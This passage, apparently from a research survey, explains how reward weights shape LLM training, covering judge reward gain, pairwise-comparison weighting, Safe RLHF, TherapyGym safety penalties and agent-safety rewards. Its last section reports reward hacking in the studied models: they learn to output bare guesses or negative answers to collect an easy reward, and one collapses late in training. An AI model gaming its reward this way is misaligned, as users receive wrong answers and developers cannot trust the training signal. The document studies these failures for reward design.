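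These results don't make the 0.45 weight on coherence a mistake, because NVIDIA fitted the weights to a benchmark, and that search took the spread of scores into account. But a designer who chose 0.45 to make coherence count for a quarter of the decision would have misjudged its actual influence.

Effective weights also change during training. If all 16 answers in a GRPO group score 4 out of 4 for coherence, the coherence term adds the same amount to every reward and drops out of the advantages. If the policy later starts producing rambling answers, the coherence scores spread out and the term affects the advantages again. A developer may want this, but it means the nominal weights don't show how much each item affects training at a given moment.

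Designers can bring nominal and effective weights closer together by dividing each item's scores by their standard deviation. In HelpSteer2, one point of coherence would then count almost twice as much as one point of helpfulness if both items had the same nominal weight. This would also magnify noise in the coherence scores, since annotators often disagreed about them.

### Reward gain

Rubric criteria have the same problem in another form, because a judge is more confident about some criteria than others. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges whose scores reflect their confidence. The judge reads an answer and a criterion, then replies Yes or No. Its score is the log-probability of Yes minus the log-probability of No, so a large positive score means a confident Yes.

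A criterion's *reward gain*, $\Delta_k$, is the judge's average score for answers that really satisfy the criterion minus its average score for answers that don't. Fan and colleagues show that a criterion with weight $w_k$ has a coefficient of $w_k \Delta_k$ in the expected reward. Suppose a judge gives +12 to answers that mention a pharmacist and −12 to those that don't, but +2 for a clear explanation and −2 for an unclear one. The gains are 24 and 4, so with equal weights, mentioning a pharmacist counts six times as much as explaining things clearly.

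The researchers measured real gains on PointRubric, a dataset with a correct verdict for every criterion. With Mistral-7B, a small model, as the judge, the gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of about 9.3. When the scores were rounded to 0 or 1, the gains averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of about 0.37. They remained unequal because the judge makes more mistakes on some criteria than on others.

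To see what unequal gains do to a ranking, the researchers split the difference between two rewards into three parts. Let $Y_{ik}$ be 1 if answer $i$ really satisfies criterion $k$ and 0 if not, and let $S_i$ be the number of criteria it satisfies. The judge's score is then $a_k + \Delta_k Y_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}$, where $a_k$ is the average score for answers that fail the criterion and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is whatever is left over. With equal weights,

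$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta (S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{B} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{G} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{E}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. $B$ is the difference there would be if every gain were average and the judge had no noise. $G$ is the effect of unequal gains, and $E$ is the effect of noise.

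For example, suppose three criteria have gains of 4, 4 and 16, which average 8. Answer $i$ satisfies the first two and answer $j$ only the third, so $i$ should win. $B$ is 8/3, or 2.67, and $G$ is (−4 − 4 − 8)/3, or −5.33. Answer $j$ wins by 2.67 even with no noise, because the only criterion it satisfies is the one the judge is surest about.

Real errors followed this pattern. On PointRubric, the Mistral-7B scores correctly ordered 99.0% of pairs when $G$ was positive and 86.4% when it was negative. The rankings got worse when Fan and colleagues tried to fix this by rescaling every criterion so that all gains equalled 1, even though they used the correct verdicts, which a developer would not normally have. The table gives the percentage of groups of answers ranked in exactly the right order.

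| Judge | Dataset | Original scores | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% |

Rescaling removes $G$ but inflates $E$. If the judge's noise on a criterion is typically 3 points, dividing by a gain of 24 makes it equal to an eighth of a satisfied criterion, while dividing by a gain of 4 makes it equal to three-quarters of one. The unequal gains were useful because they gave more influence to the criteria the judge could assess reliably.

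In these tests, the correct order ranks answers by the number of criteria they satisfy. This weights every criterion equally, so the percentages measure how closely a reward follows that definition of quality, not whether people would prefer the winning answers.

A further test used PointRubric's official weights, 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones, and defined the right order by the official total. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, a reward that used the official weights matched that order better than one that used equal weights in four, worse in four and equally well in two. Weights that a small network learned from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten. A designer can therefore write 3-to-1 weights into the formula and get no closer to the intended ranking than with equal weights, because the judge's gains also multiply the weights.

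Fan and colleagues propose limiting extreme scores. For each group of answers, their method divides all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside the medians to the nearer one. No single criterion can then contribute more than the distance between the medians. This raised the share of perfectly ordered PointRubric groups from 75.3% to 77.2% with Mistral-7B, and raised the share in the other three combinations by between half a percentage point and five percentage points.

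The difference was larger after training. The researchers trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks, using either the original or the limited scores with the same equal nominal weights, and tested it on WritingBench, which scores writing from 10 to 100. The untrained model scored 43.3. Averaged over three runs each, the models trained on the original scores reached 45.8 and those trained on the limited scores reached 52.2.

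### Weights from pairwise comparisons

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for better nominal weights. They begin with a case where equal weights fail. When someone asks for the capital of France, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscores a plain "Paris", because two minor criteria outweigh one essential one.

To weight criteria, Yang and colleagues show a language model two at a time and ask which is more important for the user's request. They don't ask for the weights directly because models are inconsistent at giving numerical ratings. The model sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. The researchers record the results in a table $A$, where the entry $a_{ij}$ is a fixed number $\alpha$ if criterion $i$ is more important than $j$, $1/\alpha$ if it is less important, and 1 otherwise.

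They turn the table into weights with a method that Thomas Saaty published in 1977 for setting priorities. If the comparisons agreed perfectly with some set of weights, every $a_{ij}$ would equal $w_i/w_j$. Multiplying row $i$ of the table by the weights would then give $w_i$ once for each of the $K$ criteria, or $K w_i$ in total. In matrix form,

$$A w = \lambda w$$

with $\lambda = K$. The weights are therefore an *eigenvector* of the table, a list of numbers that the table rescales without changing their proportions. Real comparisons rarely agree perfectly, but the eigenvector for the largest $\lambda$ still exists and serves as a compromise.

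Suppose the criteria are a correct dose, a warning about side effects and a friendly tone, in decreasing order of importance, and $\alpha$ is 2. If the dose is worth twice the warning and the warning twice the tone, the dose should be worth four times the tone, but the table can only record 2. The eigenvector gives weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, so the dose is worth about 2.5 times the tone. These weights keep the criteria in their original order, and Yang and colleagues prove that this always happens when the comparisons contain no cycles.

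The largest $\lambda$ also measures how much the comparisons conflict. It equals $K$ when they agree perfectly and is larger otherwise. Saaty's consistency index is $(\lambda - K)/(K - 1)$, which is 0.03 in this example. If the model had instead preferred the dose to the warning, the warning to the tone and the tone to the dose, the index would be 0.25 and all three weights would be equal. Yang and colleagues divide the index by its average for random tables of the same size. If the result is above a threshold, the model repeats every comparison with its earlier reasons in view, and the new table replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

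They tested the weights on six benchmarks that pair two answers to a prompt and record which is better. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table includes the labels that Gunjal and colleagues used, such as Essential and Optional, which GPT-4.1 assigned in these tests.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Numbers assigned directly | Importance labels | Pairwise comparisons |
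|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 76.2% |

Weights based on pairwise comparisons beat equal weights by 2.6 percentage points on average, and those based on labels did so by 1.5. Asking for numbers directly gained only 0.2 points and did slightly worse than equal weights on two benchmarks. Some of the improvement may come from breaking ties, which earned half credit and are common when yes-or-no verdicts are weighted equally.

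The researchers chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may slightly overstate how well their method works, but its advantage over equal weights held for every $\alpha$ of 2 or more that they tried. The comparisons give an order of importance, but the size of the differences still depends heavily on a number the researchers picked.

Changing the judge model affected accuracy far more than any change of weights in the table. With equal weights on JudgeBench, accuracy was 58.9% when GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria and 80.2% when Gemini-3.5-Flash did.

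Designers' values also enter the method through the instructions for comparing criteria. These tell the model to rank a criterion tied to an explicit requirement in the user's request above one about general quality, and to call two criteria equal if the request gives no reason to rank them. These rules suit a request for exactly three bullet points, but for the painkiller question they could give an unrequested warning no more weight than a polite tone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may lack the knowledge to rank criteria in fields such as healthcare, and suggest adding experts' comparisons.

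Another limit is the number of queries, since ten criteria require 90 for one prompt before any revision. The developer has to run these queries only once per prompt, however many answers the policy writes.

The researchers then trained three small models with GRPO on real users' prompts, using the weights as rewards. The next table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answer to a reference answer on AlpacaEval 2.0, after correcting for length.

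| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

The new weights also beat equal weights on the two other benchmarks for all three models. However, GPT-4.1 both compared the criteria and judged the final answers, so a policy that learned GPT-4.1's priorities would do well even if users had different priorities.

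### Why agreement can break down in training

Rescoring tests use existing answers, while training produces new ones. In an ordinary collection of answers, some are good on every item and some are bad on every item, and any positive weights rank the good ones above the bad. Training makes the bad ones rare. When the remaining answers are compared, one is mainly better on some items and worse on others, and those are the pairs that different weights can rank differently.

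A simple model illustrates this. Suppose that the best answers a policy could write have a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$ such that $h^2 + s^2 = 1$, so that more of one means less of the other. The answer with the highest weighted total then has

$$h = \frac{w_h}{\sqrt{w_h^2 + w_s^2}}, \qquad s = \frac{w_s}{\sqrt{w_h^2 + w_s^2}}$$

With a safety weight of 0.3, training that ran to the end would produce answers with a helpfulness of 0.92 and a safety of 0.39, close to the scores of the thorough painkiller answer. With a safety weight of 0.6, it would produce answers with scores of 0.55 and 0.83, close to those of the cautious one. The two rewards might have ranked nearly every pair in the original collection the same way and still have trained very different models.

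The shape of the trade-off matters as much as the weights. If the best answers satisfied $h + s = 1$ instead, any safety weight below 0.5 would lead to $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, and any weight above 0.5 would lead to the reverse. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 would then change nothing, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 would produce the opposite model. Real training stops well short of these extremes, partly because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but nobody knows the shape beforehand.

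In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to score a coding agent's first 40 steps on a task, then compared the scores with the results of the software tests at the end, which gave them an outside standard for judging the weights. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the criteria and proposed weights, which the researchers found could overemphasise secondary behaviour and underweight the main way a task goes wrong.

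One rescoring experiment kept the criteria and the judge's scores fixed and searched for weights that agreed better with the test results. On 3,410 pairs not used in the search, agreement rose from 66.4% to 72.9%. That is a large gain from changing only the weights, but the figure is optimistic because the held-out pairs came from the same attempts as the pairs used for fitting.

During training, the rubric rewards agreed with the test results on only 60.9% of 21,938 pairs, and average agreement ranged from 53.9% to 70.1%. Yao and colleagues caution against comparing this directly with the earlier figure, noting that as the agent learned, its attempts drifted away from the ones used to build the rubrics. The rubric may also have rewarded good early steps in attempts that failed later.

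Modest agreement was still enough for useful training. Agents trained on the rubric rewards solved 51.6% of the test tasks, compared with 49.7% for agents trained on the test results themselves. The paper's appendix may partly explain this. It shows that random errors in a reward shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{B}$ when training averages over $B$ groups of answers, while errors that keep pushing the policy in the same direction don't shrink. Two rewards could therefore agree equally often with a standard and train very different policies. A badly chosen weight seems likely to cause the second, more dangerous kind of error, since it favours the same item on prompt after prompt.

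### Leaving an item out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) includes a theorem about the extreme case in which an item has a weight of zero. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and a machine's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so increasing one can mean reducing another.

In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and values the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, the machine maximizes it with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, which gives the designer a total of 14.1.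 In the researchers' simulation, the designer's true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell, whichever two attributes the objective included.

According to one theorem, if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

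A second theorem gives conditions under which this tradeoff isn't worthwhile. Loosely, if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, the person's utility eventually drops below any given level. This holds for every continuous objective that increases with the included attributes, and so for every set of positive weights on them. A designer who has left out privacy can't make up for it by adjusting the weights on helpfulness and politeness.

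The conditions are strong, and training a chatbot may not meet them. The theorem concerns optimisation without limit, while developers penalise drift and stop training at some point. The rewarded attributes may also capture an omitted quality, as they partly did with safety in NVIDIA's reward models, which scored well on RewardBench's safety category without a separate safety attribute. The mechanism is still plausible on a small scale. Because answers have limited room and readers have limited patience, training that gives no reward for warnings can favour using the space for something else.

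*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on this model but gives the machine an objective that includes every attribute people care about. It finds conditions under which that objective can still be catastrophic. The weighted sum with $h^2 + s^2 = 1$ shows a mild version of this. A safety weight of 0.01 keeps safety in the formula, but the highest-scoring answer has a safety score of about 0.01.

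Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the problem. One is to stop the machine from changing the omitted attributes, which is hard when nobody has listed them. Another is to keep revising the objective. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

which is how much the person's utility $U$ gains from a little more of attribute $i$, relative to how much of the limited resource $C$ it uses up. If the objective always includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the machine wastes nothing, small improvements in the objective are guaranteed to be real improvements. After a while, the included attributes become plentiful and their sensitivities fall, so the person has to choose again.

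This gives developers a reason to change weights during training without changing their definition of a good answer. If a small gain in safety is worth a great deal in an unsafe model and very little in an overcautious one, no fixed weight can be right for both. The weights would be the slopes of a curved utility function at the model's current levels of helpfulness and harmlessness, so they would change as those levels changed. To revise the weights this way while keeping the same definition of a good answer, developers would first need to specify the function.

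## Training experiments that vary the weights

Rescoring existing answers can show how often two sets of weights rank them differently, but not whether that difference changes a trained model. Testing this requires training the same model several times and changing only the reward weights. Each setting needs another training run, so researchers usually try a few settings and train once with each, which makes small differences hard to tell from chance.

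If the judge that provided the training reward also scores the trained models, a model may do well because it has learned to produce what that judge scores highly. A test with different questions and a different scorer gives better evidence that the weights changed the model's behaviour.

### A weight that training adjusts

Designers can let training adjust the weight instead of fixing it. Dai and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF*, an early method for making a model both helpful and harmless, which they tried on a 7-billion-parameter model.

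A reward model learned from annotators' judgments of which answer was more helpful, and a cost model learned from their separate judgments of which was more harmful. Annotators also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and training pushed the cost above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. A cost of zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, while a score of zero has no such meaning in a reward model trained only on comparisons.

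The policy then has to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit. In slightly simplified notation, with $R$ for helpfulness, $C$ for cost and $b$ for the limit, training tries to

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le b$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - b)$$

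$\lambda$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. Training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit, so that harm counts for more, and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is below the limit. At any moment the policy is learning from $R - \lambda C$, an ordinary weighted sum.

The trade-off from the mathematical analysis, in which the best possible answers satisfy $h^2 + s^2 = 1$, shows how a limit and a weight are related. If the safety score must be at least 0.8, the highest possible helpfulness is 0.6. The multiplier settles at 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, which is equivalent to a safety weight of 0.57. Lowering the required safety score to 0.6 lowers the weight to 0.43. The limit therefore determines the weight, but the designer doesn't need to know the shape of the trade-off to set the limit. This is an advantage when the trade-off is a straight line, because almost any fixed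 weight then drives the policy to one extreme, while a limit can still hold the safety score at 0.8.

Dai and colleagues compared this method with fixed mixtures, which subtract a constant multiple of the cost from the helpfulness score. Very small and very large constants improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moving multiplier gave a better balance than the constants in between. They judged their main results with human raters and GPT-4 as well as the two scoring models, so the evaluation was at least partly independent of the reward.

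People still have to choose the limit $b$, because training cannot determine how much harm is acceptable on average, and they have to tell the annotators what counts as unsafe. A stricter limit will usually make the model less helpful. Because the limit applies to the average, safe answers can offset dangerous ones. With a limit of zero, a policy can give one dangerous answer with a cost of 5 if it also gives five very safe answers with a cost of −1 each.

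### The safety penalty in TherapyGym

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, trained a model to act as a therapist and tried several fixed penalties for unsafe behaviour. The model, Qwen3-4B, practised cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and test unhelpful thoughts, on patients that another language model played. After each ten-turn conversation, a judge rated nine therapeutic skills from 0 to 6 and checked for four failures. These were giving medical advice and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or the patient's difficulty in functioning. The published reward is

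$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{9} \frac{\text{skill}_i}{6} - \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{4} f_j$$

where each $f$ is 1 if the failure occurred and 0 if it didn't. Here $\lambda$ is a constant that the researchers chose. They tried 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0.

| Penalty | Average skill (0 to 1) | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 1.0 | unstable training | no figures |

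Training with no penalty made the model a much more skilful therapist but a slightly less safe one. It failed to address a crisis in 70% of conversations, compared with 10% for the model trained with a penalty of 0.1. The safer model also scored higher on skill, so there is no sign here that safety reduced skill. A policy needs only a small incentive to avoid a failure if it can do so without losing skill.

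It is less clear how small the incentive was. Under the formula, ignoring a suicidal patient lowers the reward by 0.1, less than the 1/6 (about 0.17) the model would gain from one extra rating point on a single skill. Huang and colleagues say the larger penalties destabilised training because they often made the total reward negative early on. But GRPO only compares rewards within a group, so a negative total does no harm by itself.

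The arithmetic doesn't fit that explanation either. The untrained model's nine skill scores add up to about 1.4, and it committed about 1.5 failures per conversation, so its average reward would be about 1.1 with a penalty of 0.2. If the training code averaged the nine skills instead of adding them, the average reward would be about 0.01 with a penalty of 0.1 and −0.14 with a penalty of 0.2, which is much closer to what the researchers describe. Each failure would then count nine times as much, relative to the skills, as it does in the formula. The averaging is only a guess, but an unstated division like this would change the penalty's relative weight more than doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 does.

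The evidence on the penalty is also not independent of the reward, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the judge for both the reward and the scores in the table. Two clinicians rated 20 conversations from the untrained model and 20 from the model trained with a penalty of 0.1, without knowing which was which. In their ratings, the failure rate fell from 0.38 to 0.20, a smaller drop than in the judge's scores. They did not rate the model trained without a penalty.

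In a separate set of conversations rated by clinical experts, the judge flagged 52 failures to deal with a risk of harm. The experts agreed with only 21 of them, though the judge missed only 5. The penalty therefore probably applied to many conversations that an expert would have passed. Huang and colleagues prefer this kind of error for safety screening because missing a crisis is worse than a false alarm. In a training reward, however, false alarms also affect the model's behavior, perhaps by teaching it to bring up suicide with patients who are only tired.

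### How a reliability test redefined good therapy

Huang and colleagues used a rating scale with 11 skills, but their reward includes only nine. Two clinicians rated the same 23 conversations, and the researchers dropped any skill on which the clinicians' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.35 or lower. This removed guided discovery (0.23) and the application of CBT techniques (0.35).

Dropping items that experts can't agree on makes sense because a judge's ratings of them will probably be noisy, and noise makes a poor reward. But dropping an item is harmless only when the remaining items measure the same thing. One item dropped for rater disagreement was guided discovery, which means asking questions that lead patients to examine their own beliefs instead of telling them what to think. Without that item, a therapist who tells patients the answers can earn the same reward as one who helps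 patients find them.

The test was also imprecise because it used only 23 conversations, which left a margin of error between about 0.2 and 0.45 on these figures. Interpersonal effectiveness stayed in the reward with an agreement of 0.37, but another sample could easily have removed it and kept the techniques. Recalculating agreement by resampling the conversations gave 0.36 for the techniques, just above the cut-off. The clinicians may also have disagreed because they had different ideas of good guided discovery, and giving that skill a weight of zero doesn't settle which of them was right.

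In this case, guided discovery still rose from 0.11 to 0.75 and the use of CBT techniques from 0.07 to 0.63. Setting homework rose only from 0.02 to 0.17, although it had the same weight in the reward as every other skill, so the weights were a poor guide to which skills the model would learn.

This pattern suggests a reflective reading, in which a policy that gets better at CBT in general gets better at most of its parts. The opposite happens in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where omitted attributes fall to their minimum because they compete with the others for resources. CBT skills may not compete in this way, since asking a patient a good question may take no more room than giving a lecture. However, the same judge supplied the reward and scored the improvement, and the clinicians' low agreement makes its scores on these two skills hard to check. Huang and colleagues also didn't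 train a model on all 11 skills, so nobody knows how much leaving some out hurt performance.

### Rewards that tolerated different weights

Sometimes changing the weights makes little difference. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are models that use software tools to do things like delete files or send messages. The reward has four parts: whether the agent uses the right tools, passes them safe information, gives a safe final response, and helps the user. The researchers set fixed weights for each kind of task.

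| Part of the reward | Harmful tasks | Sensitive tasks | Benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Information passed to tools | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Final response | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The researchers compared these fixed weights with weights that GPT-5.1 wrote separately for every task. They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GLM-4.7-Flash once with each set, then tested them on four public safety benchmarks and one benchmark of ordinary tool use. Models trained with the fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher out of 100 on safety. Their scores for ordinary tool use ranged from 1.0 point lower to 0.8 points higher.

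These benchmarks are independent of the reward, which makes the result more convincing than one from the training judge. But Loye and colleagues don't report how much the two sets of weights differed. GPT-5.1 may well have written weights close to the fixed ones, since anyone who reads a request to steal money will put most of the weight on safety. The paper's sample rubric weights the four parts 3.0, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.0. If the parts were uncorrelated and varied equally, the total under these weights would have a correlation of 0.90 with the total under the fixed weights for harmful tasks, so the two rewards should train similar models.

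The mix of tasks also limits the weights' effect. Of the 2,353 training tasks, 2,000 were harmful and only 118 were benign. The fixed helpfulness weight is zero on harmful tasks, and its large value of 3.0 on benign tasks applies to only 5% of the data.

A more drastic experiment had larger effects. Loye and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B four times, each time removing one part of the reward.

| Part removed | Safety | Ordinary tool use |
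|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Final response | 72.1 | nearly unchanged |
| Tool use | 78.4 | nearly unchanged |
| Information passed to tools | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Helpfulness | slightly higher | 77.4 |

Removing the check on the final response lowered safety by 12 points, four times the largest difference between results with the fixed and generated weights. The reward weights can therefore affect the model. Moderate changes to them may matter little while setting one to zero matters a lot, or the weights GPT-5.1 generated may have been too similar to the fixed ones to show an effect.

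Surprisingly, removing the safety check on information passed to tools raised the safety score by 6.2 points. Loye and colleagues suggest that this check mediates a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and the model did get worse at using tools without it. A designer who raised the check's weight to make an agent safer might have made it less safe. Some of these differences could be due to chance, though, because the researchers repeated training only for models whose output had broken down.

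Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, tested a wider range of weights. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to write its own rubric for a request before answering it. One part of the reward checks the answer against a rubric from an existing dataset, and another against the model's own rubric. A smaller third part rewards the right format and a rubric of about ten criteria, so that the model can't earn easy points by writing only two trivial criteria.

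The table shows the average score on three public tests of following instructions. Each row comes from one trained model.

| Dataset rubric : model's own rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dataset rubric only | 56.81 |
| 5:3 | 57.10 |
| 1:1 | 57.13 |
| 3:5 | 57.88 |
| Model's own rubric only | 57.17 |

Yu and colleagues describe the differences between the three mixtures as within 1.3%. The mixtures actually differed by 1.7 points on IFBench, but that test has only about 300 prompts, so the difference amounts to five answers. The ratios cover a narrow range, from 5:3 to 3:5, which moves a weight only from 0.625 to 0.375. The top and bottom rows are more informative because they show results with each weight set to zero, and the average still moves by only about one point.

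This is probably because the two rubrics contain mostly the same requirements. If a user wants a reply in capital letters and under 30 words, a competent rubric from either source will include both. An answer that satisfies one rubric will therefore usually satisfy the other, so the weights make little difference.

Two other measurements were more sensitive to the weights. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.2 on two of the tests when trained on its own rubric and 39.6 when trained on the dataset's rubric, a gap of 3.6 points compared with 1.3 for the 8B model. Yu and colleagues also had another model judge answers using rubrics written by the trained 8B models. Its accuracy was 74.6% with rubrics from the model trained only on the dataset's rubrics, and 68.1% with rubrics from the model trained only on its own. The weights had changed the 8B model's criteria for a good answer, but this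 made little difference to its own test scores.

### An easy reward and a hard one

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found a case where a small weight can ruin a model. Their main examples combine a reward for correct answers to math problems with a reward for brevity or another easily produced feature. They did not test helpfulness or safety.

The analysis begins with a simplified model of training on one prompt, in which the policy has three options. It can do nothing useful and earn no reward. It can take a shortcut, such as a bare guess, which always earns the easy reward and is correct with probability $\eta$. Or it can make a proper attempt, which earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise, the attempt is correct but too long with probability $\rho$, and earns neither reward with probability $1 - \rho$.

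Suppose the formula treats the two rewards equally. An answer gets $b$ for satisfying neither, $m$ for satisfying either one, and $h$ for satisfying both. The average rewards are

$$\text{shortcut: } \eta h + (1-\eta)\,m \qquad \text{attempt: } \eta h + (1-\eta)\big(\rho m + (1-\rho)\,b\big)$$

and the shortcut's lead is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)(m-b)$$

This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. The attempt sometimes earns nothing and the shortcut never does.

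For example, when $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the attempt is correct 91% of the time and the shortcut 10% of the time. If the designer adds the two rewards with a weight of 1 each, the shortcut still earns more on average, 1.10 compared with 1.01 for the attempt.

Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO, the probability of the shortcut then approaches 1 regardless of the policy's starting behavior. The theorem holds for any formula, not just a sum, that treats the two rewards equally and gives more for one success than for none. It assumes that training continues indefinitely and that chance variation between groups averages out. In one calculation, the policy began by making a proper attempt 45% of the time and taking the shortcut 5% of the time. Proper attempts became more common at first, but the shortcut later overtook them and reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

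Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wants. Someone who valued a short wrong answer as much as a long right one would be satisfied with the result. Li and colleagues make this explicit by judging the policy against a separate "true" reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum, the takeover counts as hacking only when $\rho$ times the true weight on correctness exceeds the true weight on brevity. Most people who add a brevity reward presumably value correctness far more, which equal weights don't reflect.

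### Why a smaller weight may not help

The obvious remedy is to give the easy reward less weight. The theorem doesn't cover unequal weights, but judging by the average rewards, they should work. With a weight of $w_1$ on correctness and $w_2$ on brevity, attempting the problem earns more on average whenever $w_2/w_1$ is less than $\rho$, the model's chance of solving it. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this would hold for any problem the model can solve more than about 11% of the time.

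GRPO can cancel the effect of a weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard problem and all of them are wrong, but one is short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the short answer earns 0.1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the short answer's advantage is 2.65. With a brevity weight of 0.5, the mean and standard deviation are five times larger, and the advantage is still 2.65. When correctness doesn't vary within a group, any positive brevity weight gives the same advantages.

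For the case where no answer can earn both rewards, Li and colleagues calculated how large the easy reward's weight can be, as a fraction of the hard reward's weight, before the shortcut wins.

| Success rate of an attempt ($\rho$) | Limit according to average rewards | Limit under GRPO, if most answers start as attempts | Limit under GRPO, if most answers start as shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
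| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

GRPO tolerates a higher shortcut weight than the averages indicate on problems the model usually solves, and a lower one on hard problems, where the limit depends on how the policy behaves at the start of training. A limit of 0 means training favored the shortcut even when its weight was a thousandth of the other weight. Real training sets contain problems of every difficulty, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

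The training runs mostly agree with the calculations. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, with an extra reward either for answers under 200 tokens or for negative final answers. The second reward is deliberately absurd, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, and it imitates a faulty grader. The table shows the share of 1,498 new problems that each model solved in at least one of four tries.

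| Weights on correctness and the extra reward | 1.7B, brevity | 4B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| 1 and 0 | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |

The outcome measured here is also one of the items in the reward, so it isn't fully independent of the reward. But checking against a known answer doesn't depend on the weights or on a judge's taste, and most of these gaps are far larger than the reported noise of about two percentage points.

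Adding a brevity reward with equal weight led both models to write only a guess. Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, the 1.7B model trained only on correctness worked out the correct answer, 4, in 205 tokens, while the one trained with equal weights answered 1 in 8 tokens. Lowering the brevity weight to 0.1 hardly helped at either size, even though short correct solutions exist.

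When the reward for negative answers had a weight of 0.1, the 4B model trained safely, but the 1.7B model collapsed into giving negative answers almost all the time. The researchers tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but none prevented it. The untrained 4B model had solved fewer problems than the 1.7B model, so a designer could not have predicted from their starting scores which one would collapse.

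This kind of failure is easy to miss because it can appear late in training. A much larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was trained with equal weights on correctness and negative answers, and it performed about as well as the correctness-only model for most of the run. Its accuracy then collapsed to 4%, compared with 71% for the correctness-only model.

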